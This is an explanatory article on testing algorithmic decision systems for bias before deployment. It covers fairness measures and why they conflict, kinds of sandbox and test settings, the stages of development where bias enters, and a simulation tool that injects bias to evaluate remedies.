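# Testing AI decision systems for bias before deployment, in sandboxed environments

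## What is tested, how bias is measured, and what a sandbox is

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help them decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a specialist appointment or a visit from a welfare inspector. Most of this software relies on a statistical model. Developers train the model on records of past cases, and it gives each new case a score that estimates how likely the person is to repay, to do well in the job, or to have filled in a form wrongly. Errors in those scores can affect some groups more than others. Testing for bias before deployment means looking for such differences while the system cannot yet affect anyone, or can affect only a limited number of people under supervision.

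Some organisations don't test for bias at all. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Bias is a systematic difference in outcomes or errors between groups of people that the decision's purpose does not justify. A breast cancer screening programme, for example, invites far more women than men, but its purpose justifies the difference. A tester can measure the gap between two groups, but must also judge whether the purpose justifies it, because fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*).

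### From application to outcome

In Amsterdam's trial of a model that selects welfare applications for closer review, the model computes a risk score from 15 features, or inputs, drawn from each application. If the score is above 0.56, the application goes to an investigator, who may ask for the applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home before the city decides whether anything is wrong. The decision system consists of the model, its threshold, the rules around it and the people who act on its output.

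Bias can enter anywhere along that path. If caseworkers in the past were quicker to suspect foreigners, the records mark too many foreigners as suspicious, and a model that learns from those records will reproduce the pattern. Deleting nationality from the inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs can stand in for it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) gives the example of spoken language, from which a model can in effect infer race or ethnicity.

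A change in someone's score affects the decision only if it crosses the threshold. Suppose a feature tied to ethnicity raises one applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.45, still below the threshold for an investigation. Nothing happens to her. If the same feature raises her neighbour's score from 0.55 to 0.57 and that crosses the threshold, he is investigated. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a study of applicant-tracking software, warns that auditors who rank decisions by how strongly a protected attribute influenced the score can review the wrong people first, because much of that influence doesn't move anyone across the threshold.

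The investigator may then correct the model's mistakes or let them stand. Evidence on whether human review reduces bias is mixed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on AI-aided decisions with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and found them just as likely to follow the advice of a discriminatory AI as that of a fair one. The European Commission's account of the experiment, by the EU Policy Lab (2025), adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting on Denmark's largest job portal, found that gender fairness was higher after recruiters reviewed the AI's recommendations. On a score where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone reached at most 0.699, compared with 0.791 after review and 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand without recommendations.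 The highest scores came from recruiters who searched by hand after looking through the AI's suggestions. A tester with access only to the model would have found the 0.699 but could not have predicted the other scores.

Some newer products no longer have a human reviewer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audits twelve models that return a choice and its probability instead of text. Other software acts on the choice directly, so a biased answer becomes a rejected application or a blocked request without human review.

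The final decision can also differ from what the model's output suggests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell bias audits and so have an interest in broad ones, point out that an employer's model may produce a list of highly ranked candidates, but job offers depend on later interviews. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers and Mueller, two officials of Britain's financial regulator, also treat the model as one part of a system that includes the data pipeline, human oversight and governance. A model can pass a bias test and still be part of a system that discriminates, and the Danish figures suggest that the reverse can happen too.

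### The measures, with one example

Two groups, A and B, have 1,000 people each. In A, 20% have made an error in their application that deserves investigation, and in B, 10% have. This share is the base rate. In both groups, the system catches 75% of the people with such errors and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases (base rate) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
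| True cases the system catches | 150 of 200 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Everyone the system flags | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 165 of 1,000 (16.5%) |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 230 (35%) | 90 of 165 (55%) |
| False positive share | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those the system should not flag. It measures an honest applicant's risk of being flagged, which here is the same in both groups. The false discovery rate also counts the wrong flags, but divides them by all flags. It matters most to the investigator, because a flag on someone from A is right about two times in three, while a flag on someone from B is right less than half the time. Anyone who knew this would have reason to take flags on people from B less seriously.

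The false positive share is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people in the group, honest or not. Amsterdam chose to equalise this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In the example, the groups' shares differ by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 people per group, whereas the 20-point gap in false discovery rates is too large to be easily explained by chance.

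Statistical parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group, regardless of how many people in each group should be flagged. The system fails this test because it flags 23% of group A and 16.5% of group B. A related measure, the selection ratio, divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the most favoured group. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio depends on whether being flagged is good or bad for the person. If a flag leads to an investigation, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. The rates are then 77% for A and 83.5% for B, giving a ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold. If a flag instead led to a job interview, the ratio would be 16.5% divided by 23%, or 0.72, well below the threshold.

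An employer can compute the selection ratio from the list of people it selected, without knowing who the true cases were. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino think this practical advantage explains why New York City's law on hiring software relies on the ratio. But a model can produce equal ratios while judging one group's qualifications badly, as long as it picks the right number of people from that group.

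All of these measures compare groups. An older idea, which computer scientists call individual fairness, is that similar people should get similar predictions. A tester can check something close to this with matched cases, which are fictitious files that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. A system can do well on matched cases and badly on the measures in the table, or the reverse. The system in the example might ignore group membership completely and still produce every gap shown.

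### Why the measures conflict

In the example, error rates are equal across groups, but false discovery rates differ because B has fewer true cases to find and more honest people to flag by mistake. A developer would naturally want both to be equal, but none of the options for achieving this is good.

To lower B's false discovery rate to A's 35% while still catching 75 true cases, the system must cut its wrong flags in B from 90 to 40. An honest person in B would then have a 4.4% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 10% for an honest person in A. The system cannot reach 35% by keeping the 90 wrong flags and adding correct ones, because it would need to catch about 169 true cases and B has only 100. The developer could instead make the system worse for A, so that it catches only 67 of A's 200 true cases and 55% of its flags in A are wrong, as in B. The system would then catch 33%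 of true cases in A and 75% in B.

Chouldechova put the general relation into one equation. In the terms used here, with p for a group's base rate, it reads:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × share of true cases caught

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.533 × 0.75, or 0.10. For group B it is 0.111 × 1.2 × 0.75, also 0.10. If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless prediction is perfect. With no wrong flags, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate are both zero whatever the value of p.

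Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova checked data from Broward County, Florida, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and confirmed both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a rating that was equally likely to be correct for both groups had to produce some gap of the kind ProPublica found. That gap can still cause harm. If a high-risk rating brings a heavier penalty, then among people who do not reoffend,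 the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the heavy penalty and the light one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a similar result for scores without any threshold. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people in the group with a score of 0.3, about 30% are true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases do too. They proved that all three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the same trade-off applies to a panel of human caseworkers as to a model.

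Later work extends the conflict to other measures. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, equal flagging rates and equal error rates are incompatible unless selection is random. As the table illustrates, a system that has equal error rates and finds true cases better than chance will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Removing group information from the inputs does not solve the problem, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). If base rates differ and the features carry no information about group membership, either overall or separately among true cases and among the rest, they cannot predict the outcome.

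Bell and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners do not need exact equality in practice, and that if they accept a small margin of error, many models come close on several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. A more accurate version of the example partly supports them. If the system still catches 75% of true cases but wrongly flags only 20 people in A and 14 in B, the false positive rates are 2.5% and 1.6%, the false discovery rates are 12% and 16%, and no gap exceeds four percentage points. Yet an honest person in A is still 1.6 times as likely to face a needless investigation. Whether the rates count as close depends on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio, and someone has to choose which to use.

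A bias test that reports only one measure can hide the trade-offs made to score well on it, a point that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) makes about studies of bias remedies. Base rates can also mislead, because they come from records. In the COMPAS debate, "reoffending" meant a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates on which the argument depends is partly a product of policing.

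### Two meanings of "sandbox"

People in this field use the word "sandbox" in two senses. In computing, a sandbox is an isolated place to run a program. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from any resources it is not authorised to use. In bias testing, the isolation keeps the model's output away from decisions about real people. *NayaOne's AI Sandbox*, a vendor's description on the British government's website, is typical. The company rents out an environment that has no connection to the customer's own network and comes with tools for detecting bias in datasets and models. Customers can run fairness tests there on synthetic data. The description is sales material and gives no evidence of how well the tests work. A drawback of the isolation is that it also excludes live data and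 the staff who would act on the output.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority supervises the development or testing of a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that companies can examine new legal questions under the authorities' guidance before a product reaches the market, and that an exit report sets out what they did and learned. A firm that mainly needs an answer about the law might go through such a scheme without testing for bias.

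The two can overlap. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries: 49 regulatory ones, 23 "operational" ones that provide data, software or infrastructure for testing, and 18 hybrids. Operational sandboxes are probably undercounted, since companies and agencies often run them internally and do not advertise them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has separate schemes for different stages. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting. Its AI Live Testing scheme is for firms ready to use a system in the market, so it involves little isolation. The FCA lists NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first firms to take part in live testing.

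Broadly defined, a sandbox is a setting in which someone can run and measure a system while its output has no effect, or only a limited and supervised effect, on real people.

### Test settings, from invented people to real decisions

Simulation is the least realistic setting and the safest, since no real person can be harmed. The tester invents the population, as in the example of groups A and B, and so knows the truth about everyone in it. The tester can also add a known bias, a technique called bias injection, to see whether a test detects it or a remedy removes it. But the results can be falsely reassuring, because invented applicants behave only as the tester assumed they would.

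Matched-case tests also use fictitious applicants, but they test the real system or the real reviewers. If two files differ only in the name and get different treatment, the name is the cause, and the tester can establish this without a record of true outcomes. The tests don't put real applicants at risk, and the harm is usually limited to some wasted time for employers who don't know the CVs are fictitious. The method leaves out how real groups differ in their schooling, languages and records, so it can miss bias that arises when a system uses one of these differences as a stand-in for ethnicity.

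Replay runs the system on real people's past cases, whose decisions are already on file. The mix of cases is genuine, with the gaps and mistakes that real files have. The old decisions don't change, so the main risk is to people's privacy, especially because a tester who wants to compare ethnic groups needs to know who belongs to which. The harder problem is that the city knows whether an application contained an error only if someone investigated it. Because of this gap, which researchers call selective labels, the tester may be unable to count the true cases that everybody missed, which are needed for the denominator. Past cases also come from a past population. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of medical AI, cautions that a model with equitable results on old records may still behave differently after deployment.

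In a silent run, which addresses that last difficulty, the system processes live cases as they arrive, but nobody who decides on them sees the output. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, this adds the current mix of patients, the variation in how scans are made, and the context of the daily workflow. *The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 during a silent run. AUC measures how well a model ranks true cases above others, and 0.50 is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

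Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers who conducted an international review of such trials consider them low-risk. This seems fair, but some risk remains, because no one reads the alert if the model picks up a sick child whom the doctors overlook. A silent run also doesn't show how the doctors would have reacted to the alert. The review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such evaluations, with relatively little in them about how people interact with the system.

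That requires the output to reach the people who decide, which happens in a live pilot. A live pilot is the only one of these settings that covers the whole path from the form to the investigator's visit, and the first in which the 80 honest people in group A and the 90 in group B would actually be visited. A time limit and close supervision reduce the number of people exposed, but they do not solve the problem of selective labels, because investigators still visit only the people the system flags. To find out whom it misses, the tester also has to send investigators to some unflagged people, and 810 of the 835 unflagged people in group B have done nothing wrong.

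## At which stage of development bias enters

Bias can enter at every stage, from choosing what to predict to reusing a system's own decisions as data. One of the most thoroughly studied cases is an algorithm that chose American patients for extra care. Its bias came from the choice of what to predict, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it.

The stage matters because the same symptom can need different remedies. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two invented cases. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her colleague's model rates women as less suitable for laboratory jobs. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels, the recorded answers that the model learns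 to predict, are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings from the same source carry the same prejudice. A bias test would have shown both of them a gap between men and women, but not its cause.

### The stages in order

A developer first has to turn a goal into something a model can predict. A tax authority choosing whom to audit can predict how much tax each person has failed to report, or whether the amount exceeds some limit. If one taxpayer has a 20% chance of hiding $50,000 and another has a 60% chance of hiding $2,000, a model that predicts the amount ranks the first higher, with an expected $10,000 against $1,200. A model that predicts whether someone is hiding more than $1,000 ranks the second higher, at 60% against 20%. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on the whole development process, reports that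 this choice greatly changes who gets audited.

Bias can next enter when records are collected. If a group has few of them, the model has little to learn from. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs for training image-recognition software, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising bridegrooms, among other things, in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India. According to Black and colleagues, experiments have found that collecting more data does not always narrow the gaps between groups in selection or error rates.

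Labels can be biased even when every group has plenty of records. A developer who wants to predict patients' pain may use painkiller prescriptions as the label, since nobody can measure pain directly. If doctors take one group's pain less seriously and prescribe it fewer painkillers, a model trained on those labels will underestimate that group's pain.

Features can stand in for group membership, as in the earlier example of spoken language. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, NIST Special Publication 1270) describes a hiring model that includes the distance from an applicant's home to the workplace. Long commutes may well make people quit, but the feature also counts against everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Preparing the data carries a similar risk. Records from marginalised groups may have more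 missing values, so a developer who deletes incomplete records may delete more of theirs. Filling in the missing values can also affect groups differently. In medical experiments that Black and colleagues review, different ways of filling them in produced models with very similar overall performance but different accuracy gaps between groups.

During training, a single model may have to fit groups that differ in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a disease progresses differently in men and women and most of the records come from men, the model that is most accurate overall may fit men well and women badly. Techniques with another purpose can also make a model less fair. Several studies have found this effect with differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in the data.

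Bias can next enter when the organisation sets the threshold above which the system flags a case. Developers often test a model with a threshold of 0.5, and the organisation later raises it because it has staff for only so many cases. Suppose 30% of each of two groups score above 0.5, but 12% of one group and 4% of the other score above 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags both groups at the same rate. At 0.8, it flags the first group at three times the rate of the second, even though the model hasn't changed.

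After launch, people may use the system for something it was not built to do. Schwartz and colleagues describe an algorithm that several American cities had for prescreening homeless people who needed housing. Some cities used it for the full assessment instead, and its developers began to phase it out.

Finally, the system's decisions produce the data for its next version. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that monitors workers at one factory more closely than at others. It records more mistakes there, which seems to justify monitoring that factory even more closely. People can also disappear from the data because they stop using a system that serves them badly. Non-native English speakers, for instance, are less likely to use voice assistants, so developers collect fewer recordings of their speech for training.

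### How two frameworks divide the process

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, the first version of their paper, name six sources of harm and tie each to a step in the process:

- Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and an image search that reproduced this figure would be accurate but might still do harm.
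- Representation bias arises when the data contain too little about some of the people the system will be used on.
- Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity, or a worse one for some groups.
- Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones.
- Evaluation bias comes from test data or measures that do not suit the intended use.
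- Deployment bias occurs when people use or interpret the finished system inappropriately.

The final version, from 2021, adds a seventh source, learning bias, for training choices that widen the gaps between groups.

Schwartz and colleagues divide the development process into pre-design, design and development, deployment, and a fourth stage, testing and evaluation, which continues throughout the other three. They also classify bias by its origin. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, statistical bias from unrepresentative data and unsuitable calculations, and human bias from errors of judgement. All three kinds of bias can occur at any stage.

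The frameworks disagree about where the process starts. Suresh and Guttag's begins with data collection and treats a badly chosen label as a measurement problem. NIST's begins earlier, with who frames the problem and whether it calls for AI at all. The tax authority's choice between amounts and yes-or-no answers would fall under measurement in Suresh and Guttag's framework and under pre-design in NIST's. The frameworks also differ on testing, which is a step near the end for Suresh and Guttag and a continuous activity for NIST. NIST adopted this view after an earlier draft that had only three stages, none of them for testing.

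A third difference is how the two frameworks treat human bias. Suresh and Guttag count prejudice among the workers who label a dataset as measurement bias, because it affects the data at that stage. Schwartz and colleagues treat human bias as a separate category, partly because they think organisations turn to technical fixes too readily. Their approach draws more attention to managers and caseworkers, while Suresh and Guttag's gives a developer a more specific place to look. Both frameworks are based on examples and earlier literature, and neither measures how much bias each stage adds.

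### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers could see things outsiders rarely can, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what it was built to predict, and what later happened to the patients. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

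The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the upper cutoff, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

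The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, without using race. It relied on the assumption that care costs more for people who need more of it. This is generally true, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, less trust in the health system and worse treatment by doctors.

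A test that checks predictions against the same label the model was trained on cannot reveal this bias. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,000, because she sees fewer specialists. A perfect model predicts exactly those amounts, so a tester who compares the predictions with the bills finds no error, yet the Black patient ranks lower for help. In the real data, Black and white patients with similar scores also had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores, $35,541 and $34,059. Measured against cost, the algorithm was close to unbiased. A more accurate model would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the difference in spending more faithfully. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with a second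 measure, the patients' health.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a model with a better target. The simulation replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used health records from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no real model would have.

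They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores were as follows.

| What the model predicts | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
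| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose. This result is stronger evidence about which stage matters than the 46.5%, because it shows what a developer could have achieved by changing one decision.

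The doctors who made the final choice corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. If they had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. By 2022 the case had become a standard cautionary example, and Schwartz and colleagues use it to show how a convenient stand-in can disadvantage a group with poor access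 to care.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of need too. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often can look healthier than they are. If this affects Black patients more, the true gap was larger than the study found.

### Experiments on development choices

Obermeyer and colleagues varied the first stage and held the rest constant. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, kept the first stage constant and varied many of the later ones. They used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They listed nine choices a developer would have to make, with two to five options each. These included whether to leave race and sex out of the inputs, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to prepare age and income,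 which of four types of model to use, and where to set the cutoff. Then they built all 61,440 combinations. Psychologists invented this method, called multiverse analysis, to check how far a result depends on a researcher's choices.

The fairness gap for each variant was the largest difference between any two racial groups in either the share of true cases caught or the false positive rate, whichever difference was larger. Across the variants, the gap ranged from 0, meaning no difference, to 1, the largest possible. It was only weakly correlated with overall performance (0.15 and 0.19 on two common measures). A developer who simply picks the most accurate variant could therefore end up with either a small gap or a large one.

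The most influential choice was how to divide the records into training and test sets, which many developers would barely think about. A developer can split the records at random, or keep the proportions of insured people, of each racial group, or of both the same in the two sets. This choice alone explained 37.5% of the variation in the gap. The cutoff alone explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained another 31.3%. Nothing else reached 1%. Removing race from the inputs, which many people would try first, did not on its own have one of the ten largest effects.

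The cutoff's effect on fairness depended on the split. A cutoff that singled out 10% of people produced the least fair models when the split balanced insured and uninsured people, but the fairest models on average with every other kind of split. An experimenter who varied only the cutoff could have reached either conclusion, depending on which split they used.

Some of this may be due to the measure, which is the biggest gap between any two groups. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, so a few people could change that gap a lot, and the split determines which of them end up in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis five times with different random splits and got very similar results, so the finding is not due to one unusual split. It could still look different in a dataset with larger minority groups.

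Simson and colleagues next kept the models fixed and varied only the test. A tester could compare each racial group separately or white people with everyone else, include or exclude the smallest groups, and use all the data or only part of it, such as the data from Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to test the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the result varied by at least 0.9 between versions of the test, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model had a gap of 0.64 in the original test and none in another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking". An organisation can make this harder by choosing the test before anyone sees the results, or by publishing the results of all reasonable versions.

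In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then built models from different combinations of features and measured the disparity in each. One was less discriminatory but performed somewhat worse. By the time they finished, Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think a search across all stages of development might have found a better model sooner, which is plausible, but nobody tried it in this case.

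### Whether any stage is the worst

These experiments do not support a ranking of all the stages. Simson and colleagues kept the target and labels fixed, so their percentages apply only to later choices. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing such an algorithm. Their results show that this choice can matter a great deal, but they did not compare it with thousands of ways of splitting the data or setting the cutoff. The interaction between split and cutoff is a deeper problem for any ranking, because if the effect of one choice depends on another, no stage has a fixed share of the bias that would carry over to the next system.

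The number of studies on each stage is also a poor guide to where bias enters. Black and colleagues collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a particular stage. Most of those were about the modelling stage, especially remedies there. Few examined how organisations choose what to predict, or what happens after deployment. They attribute this to the smaller chance of a novel mathematical result in these subjects.

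Even people with technical training find it hard to trace a bias to its source. In a classroom exercise that Black and colleagues describe, 37 students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, heard a 45-minute lecture on the stages and then tried to explain harms in a field of their choice. One group looked at software that assesses risks to children and disadvantages Black families. They suggested that the software might do so because it recorded only three racial categories, white, Black and other. But Black families already had their own category, so this could not plausibly explain the harm to them. Other groups blamed "biased data" without saying what was wrong with it. The exercise was small and limited to one course, but it suggests that a list of stages is not enough to find the cause.

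A tester with limited time should start with the target variable, because a mistake there carries into every later stage and the usual bias measures do not show it.

### What a test just before launch can still inspect

Shortly before launch, the threshold is the easiest thing to check. The tester can calculate the gaps between groups at several thresholds, including the one the organisation will need if it has fewer staff than planned, and can change the threshold without retraining the model. Features and model type are harder to check because each alternative means training a new model, and the Upstart investigation shows how long this can take.

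Testing reveals gaps in the training data only if the test data do not share them. Developers usually set aside part of their dataset for testing, so people who are missing from the training records are also missing from the test. The tester can compare the dataset with the population that the system will serve, or collect new cases from underrepresented groups.

To check the target and the labels, the tester needs a second measure of what the organisation actually cares about. In the hospital study, this came from diagnoses and laboratory results. A lender might check whether applicants it rejected repaid loans elsewhere, and an employer could ask new assessors to rate a sample of candidates without seeing their names. Such data take time to find, and if they show that the target is wrong, the developer has to go back almost to the beginning. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the tasks of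 people who build and test AI, therefore has testers check assumptions about data and measurement as early as the design stage.

Misuse and feedback have not yet happened when a system is tested in a sandbox before deployment. A live pilot can show whether caseworkers treat a prescreening score as a final verdict. Feedback takes longer to appear, because it starts only when the organisation retrains the model on cases that the system selected. To detect it, the organisation has to record which cases the system selected and, as in a live pilot, check some that it did not.

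## Simulated populations and deliberately added bias

To judge a remedy for bias, a tester has to know the right decisions. Real records seldom contain them, but the tester knows all of them for simulated applicants. The tester can then deliberately add bias to the training data (bias injection), apply a remedy and count how many of the right decisions it restores.

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) deleted members of one group from the training data, then applied a common remedy that removes correlations between group membership and the other features. When they evaluated the remedy on the biased data, it seemed to help more as they added more bias. A developer with only the biased data would have seen this apparent improvement, but evaluation on the clean data showed that the remedy hardly helped.

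### The six modules of a bias sandbox

Akpinar and colleagues' sandbox is a Python library with six modules, and the user can change the settings of one without changing the others. The first module supplies the data, which can be the user's own, a standard benchmark or a simulated population. They strongly recommend a simulated population, because the sandbox treats the starting data as unbiased. The second module can add bias by deleting people's records, falsifying labels or blanking out a feature, either across a whole group or only for some of its members, such as those with favourable labels.

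The third module trains a model, and the fourth applies a remedy from Fairlearn, an open-source package. Some remedies change the data before training, some constrain the training, and some adjust each group's threshold afterwards. The fifth module measures accuracy and the gaps between groups. The sixth plots the results for each level of bias, on biased and clean data. Only the training data receive the bias, so the test data remain accurate.

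### A theorem about recovering from biased data

For their case study, Akpinar and colleagues chose a theorem from *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). It states that when training data are biased, a fairness constraint can make the model more accurate, and can even restore the best possible one. The result is surprising because developers usually expect such a constraint to reduce accuracy.

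Suppose a lender has records on 800 people from a majority and 200 from a minority. The ideal rule, the most accurate one that the available features allow, approves half of each group. In each group, 60% of the people it approves would repay, and so would 40% of those it rejects. Of the 100 minority applicants it approves, 60 would repay and 40 would default. Someone then deletes 90% of the minority's repayers from the records. Six repayers and 40 defaulters remain among those 100, so a learning algorithm that only minimises errors will reject them all.

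A constraint called equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of repayers in both groups. If the model rejects every repayer in the minority, it must do the same in the majority. Compared with the ideal rule, rejecting everyone makes 34 fewer errors in the minority, because it correctly rejects 40 defaulters and wrongly rejects 6 repayers. But it makes 80 more errors in the majority, where the ideal rule approves 240 repayers and 160 defaulters. Rejecting everyone therefore makes 46 more errors overall, so the algorithm keeps the ideal rule. The ideal rule also satisfies the constraint on the damaged records, because it approves 60% of the minority's repayers both before the deletion (60 of 100) and after it (6 of 10).

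Let r be the minority's share of the population, η (eta) the label noise, or the chance that a person's true outcome contradicts the ideal rule, and β (beta) the share of favourable minority examples that survive deletion. The constraint restores the ideal rule if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first part is the majority's pull towards the ideal rule, and the second is the minority's pull, which turns negative when the deletion is heavy. In the example, the sum is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4), or 0.092. Multiplying this by the 500 people whom the ideal rule approves gives the 46 errors. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the ideal rule approves the same share of both groups and is equally accurate for both.

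### What happens with limited data

Akpinar and colleagues tested the theorem with the example's minority share of 20% and noise of 0.4. Each simulated person had three features, and the model had only seven parameters. They used a stricter constraint, equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among repayers and also among defaulters. The theorem also covers this constraint when the only bias is the deletion of favourable minority examples. They deleted varying shares of these examples and repeated the experiment 50 times with newly simulated people.

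The constrained model made the same decision as the ideal rule in 83.7% of cases on average with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. But with 300 examples and 90% of the favourable minority examples deleted, it agreed with the ideal rule on only about 64% of minority cases, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. It had only about three favourable minority examples left to learn from. Even with 3,000 examples, the model without any remedy came closer to the ideal rule than the constrained model did when 20% or less of the favourable minority examples were deleted.

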